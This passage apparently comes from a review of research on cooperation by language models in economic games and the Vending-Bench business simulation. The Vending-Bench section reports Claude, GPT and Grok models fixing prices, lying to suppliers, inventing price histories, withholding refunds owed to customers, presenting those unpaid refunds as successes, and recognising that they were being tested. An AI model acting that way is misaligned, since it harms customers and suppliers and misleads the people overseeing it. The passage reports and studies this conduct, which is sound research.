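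Li and Shirado avoided that problem in another test by using GPT-4o throughout and changing only the procedure. Cooperation fell from 96% to 33% when the model worked through 15 steps first, and most of the fall occurred within five or six steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer lowered cooperation by 57.7%. Reasoning before an answer can therefore reduce cooperation without further training. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and they were not always neutral. In one example, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

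Ten-round games test whether reasoning helps better than single-round games do, because defection can reduce a player's later earnings. Li and Shirado ran 100 ten-round games for each mix of GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four. They told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, partly because the training data might have included text on how to play repeated games. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding, but GPT-4o gave less as the game went on. In groups with two of each model, cooperation fell from 57.5% in the first round to below 50% by the last.

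Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. In every round, each copy first chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the group with sanctions could also spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent gave the recipient one token as a reward or took three away as a punishment. Each copy would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed anything.

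| Model | Average contribution | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

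The five reasoning models, in the lower rows, contributed less than the other four. But o3-mini's contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, the opposite of what the study's title suggests, while its earnings fell below what a group earns if nobody contributes. Punishment probably explains the fall, since each token spent on it reduces the group's total earnings by four, and at the high reasoning setting o3-mini punished almost as often as it rewarded. The results for that setting and for o1-preview each come from a single run, while the others are averages of five.

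DeepSeek-V3 gave most of its tokens in this game but defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas in the other study. The number of rounds, the sanctions and the prompt differed between the studies, so neither result shows how cooperative the model is in general. The results for models from early 2025 also may not apply to newer ones, because *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that cooperation differs across both providers and model generations.

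### A year of running a vending machine

In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model makes thousands of open-ended decisions instead of choosing between two options. The model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. For one simulated year, it searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. The machine costs $2 a day, and some suppliers try to cheat. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other, but each gets its own score.

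The prompt that Andon Labs published tells the model to maximise profits and adds, "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) quotes a stronger version, which told the model to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". A model might take either sentence to mean that honesty is optional, and the second nearly states this.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing agreement. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Claude World, an unofficial site that quotes Andon Labs' report, says that Opus 4.6 falsely told a supplier that it bought only from them and got a 40% discount. In its review of the year, the model listed unpaid refunds among its successes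 because they had saved hundreds of dollars.

Later Claude models showed no steady trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that the model sometimes fixed prices, though less often than before, and that the earlier lies about refunds had stopped. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that deceptive negotiation had returned and that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models in the Arena to initiate price collusion. The model also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

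The next report, which the business magazine Inc. Russia summarised, covered Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six Arena runs and broke eleven agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. Opus 5 never lied directly to customers, but it deliberately ignored requests for refunds they were owed.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) has the newest results. None of the three models colluded, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of not mentioning duplicate shipments. Over six runs on their own, Opus 5.5 ended the year with an average of $9,235, GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. GPT-6 Sol also won three of the four Arena games.

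| Claude model | Price agreements | Deceived suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Yes, but less often | None found |
| Fable 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5 | Yes, in all six Arena runs | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | No | Yes |

A price agreement is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 a bottle, then charged $2.14 itself. If three sellers share 90 customers a day equally at the agreed price, each makes $19.50 a day. If one undercuts the others by a cent and wins all the customers, it makes $57.60. Opus 5 lost its water sales overnight and matched the lower price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management, which accepted complaints but never acted on them.

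In the game between sellers, breaking the agreement counted as defection. If every seller had cooperated by keeping it, customers, who were not players in that game, would have paid more. A high rate of cooperation therefore does not guarantee good conduct, and a model that cooperated more reliably in laboratory games might be better at sustaining a cartel.

The lack of collusion in September is encouraging but weak evidence. If Opus 5.5 joined cartels in half of its Arena games, it would still go four games without joining one about 6% of the time. It also faced different competitors than Opus 5 did, and they may have been less willing to collude.

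### The prompt and the simulation

No human rater scored these businesses, and the bank balance wasn't used to train the models during the test, so the deception must come from some combination of earlier training and the situation in the test. Ratings might have failed to discourage lies in long negotiations, which raters seldom see. Training on checkable tasks might also have contributed, because it rewards models for reaching a stated result and a bank balance is easy to check. No one has tested either explanation on Vending-Bench.

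The prompt is easier to vary. Andon Labs could run the same models with the same goal but explicitly ban lying and price fixing. If the deception stopped, the original instruction would be a large part of the cause, as the remark about mistakes was with GPT-4. If it continued, the problem would be more serious, because the models would be breaking an explicit rule. The instruction can't easily explain why Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, unless Andon Labs also changed its wording between those tests.

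Models may also recognise the test. Manthorpe writes that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation, and according to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs' researchers acknowledge that the models in the Opus 5 report knew this too. A model that takes the suppliers for characters in a game might lie to them more readily than to real people, or it might behave better than usual because it expects someone to inspect the results. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that this is no reason to dismiss the findings, because people can usually tell a game from real life, and nobody has shown that current models can.

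### Before and after training on ratings

Companies change several parts of the training between releases, so comparing two released models can't isolate the effect of ratings. Comparing checkpoints, which are saved copies of the same model, from before and after one training stage isolates it better. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Coopshift* for seven families of small open models. Each family had a base model trained only to predict text, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and an "aligned" version trained further on preferences or rewards.

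Copies of each checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds in several games. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, and in the assurance game, a project succeeds only if enough players join. The prompt stated a 99% chance of another round. The table shows average cooperation when the models could see up to forty earlier rounds. The final column compares the last two stages when the models made a single decision with no history.

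| Game | Base | After example answers | Aligned | Aligned minus previous stage, one decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% | +8.6 points |
| Common pool | 65% | 31% | 23% | +3.5 |
| Donation prisoner's dilemma | 54% | 14% | 10% | −1.7 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% | +2.7 |
| Assurance | 87% | 76% | 78% | +1.9 |

Most of the decline in cooperation occurred during fine-tuning on example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards. But the base models' higher cooperation rates may not reflect a better understanding of the games. In the donation game, they cooperated 54% of the time whether a gift's benefit was 2.4 times its cost or only 1.1 times. Fine-tuning may have made the models more responsive to the game's incentives, including those to defect. Less cooperation isn't always worse, since extra volunteers in the volunteer's dilemma add cost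 but no benefit.

Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in how models behave when they can see more of the past. Extending the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 in models trained on example answers and 10.9 in aligned models. The last training stage added 2.8 points to the decline, with a 95% interval from about −1.2 to 6.9, so it may have added nothing.

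In public goods games, aligned models cooperated more than their predecessors in a single decision but no more in repeated play. This is consistent with an objective that scores each answer separately. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a model gives less after its partner defects, the partner sees the lower contribution, and both may then cooperate less. However, the models don't seem to be calculating carefully. In a round announced as the last, withholding earns more whatever happened before, yet showing the models earlier rounds lowered their average contributions by 12 to 16 points.

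Even this design doesn't fully isolate the effect of human ratings, because it averages over training methods whose rewards come from different sources. The aligned versions used three methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback; direct preference optimisation, which fits the same reward-minus-penalty objective to comparisons without a separate reward model; and group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that can also use rewards based on checkable answers. The models had about two to eight billion parameters, and larger ones could respond differently.

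Other evidence also suggests that the cooperative tendency predates training on human ratings. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B in the prisoner's dilemma by reading off which action each layer of the network favours. The base model favoured cooperation almost completely and still did so in its final layer, where the tuned model shifted towards defection. The comparison covers all the tuning at once, so it can't separate the effect of training on ratings from that of training on example answers.

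*M-CARE* (2026) reports mutual cooperation in all rounds for Mistral 7B and Claude Sonnet, but in only 52.8% of rounds for Llama 3.1 8B. It recommends comparing models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The "before" model would have to be one already fine-tuned on example answers, because Liu and colleagues found a large change during that fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues followed one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven training stages. Cooperation rose again when reinforcement learning for instruction following came after the human feedback stage, in both single decisions and repeated games. But seeing a longer history still reduced cooperation more in the later checkpoints than in the base model.
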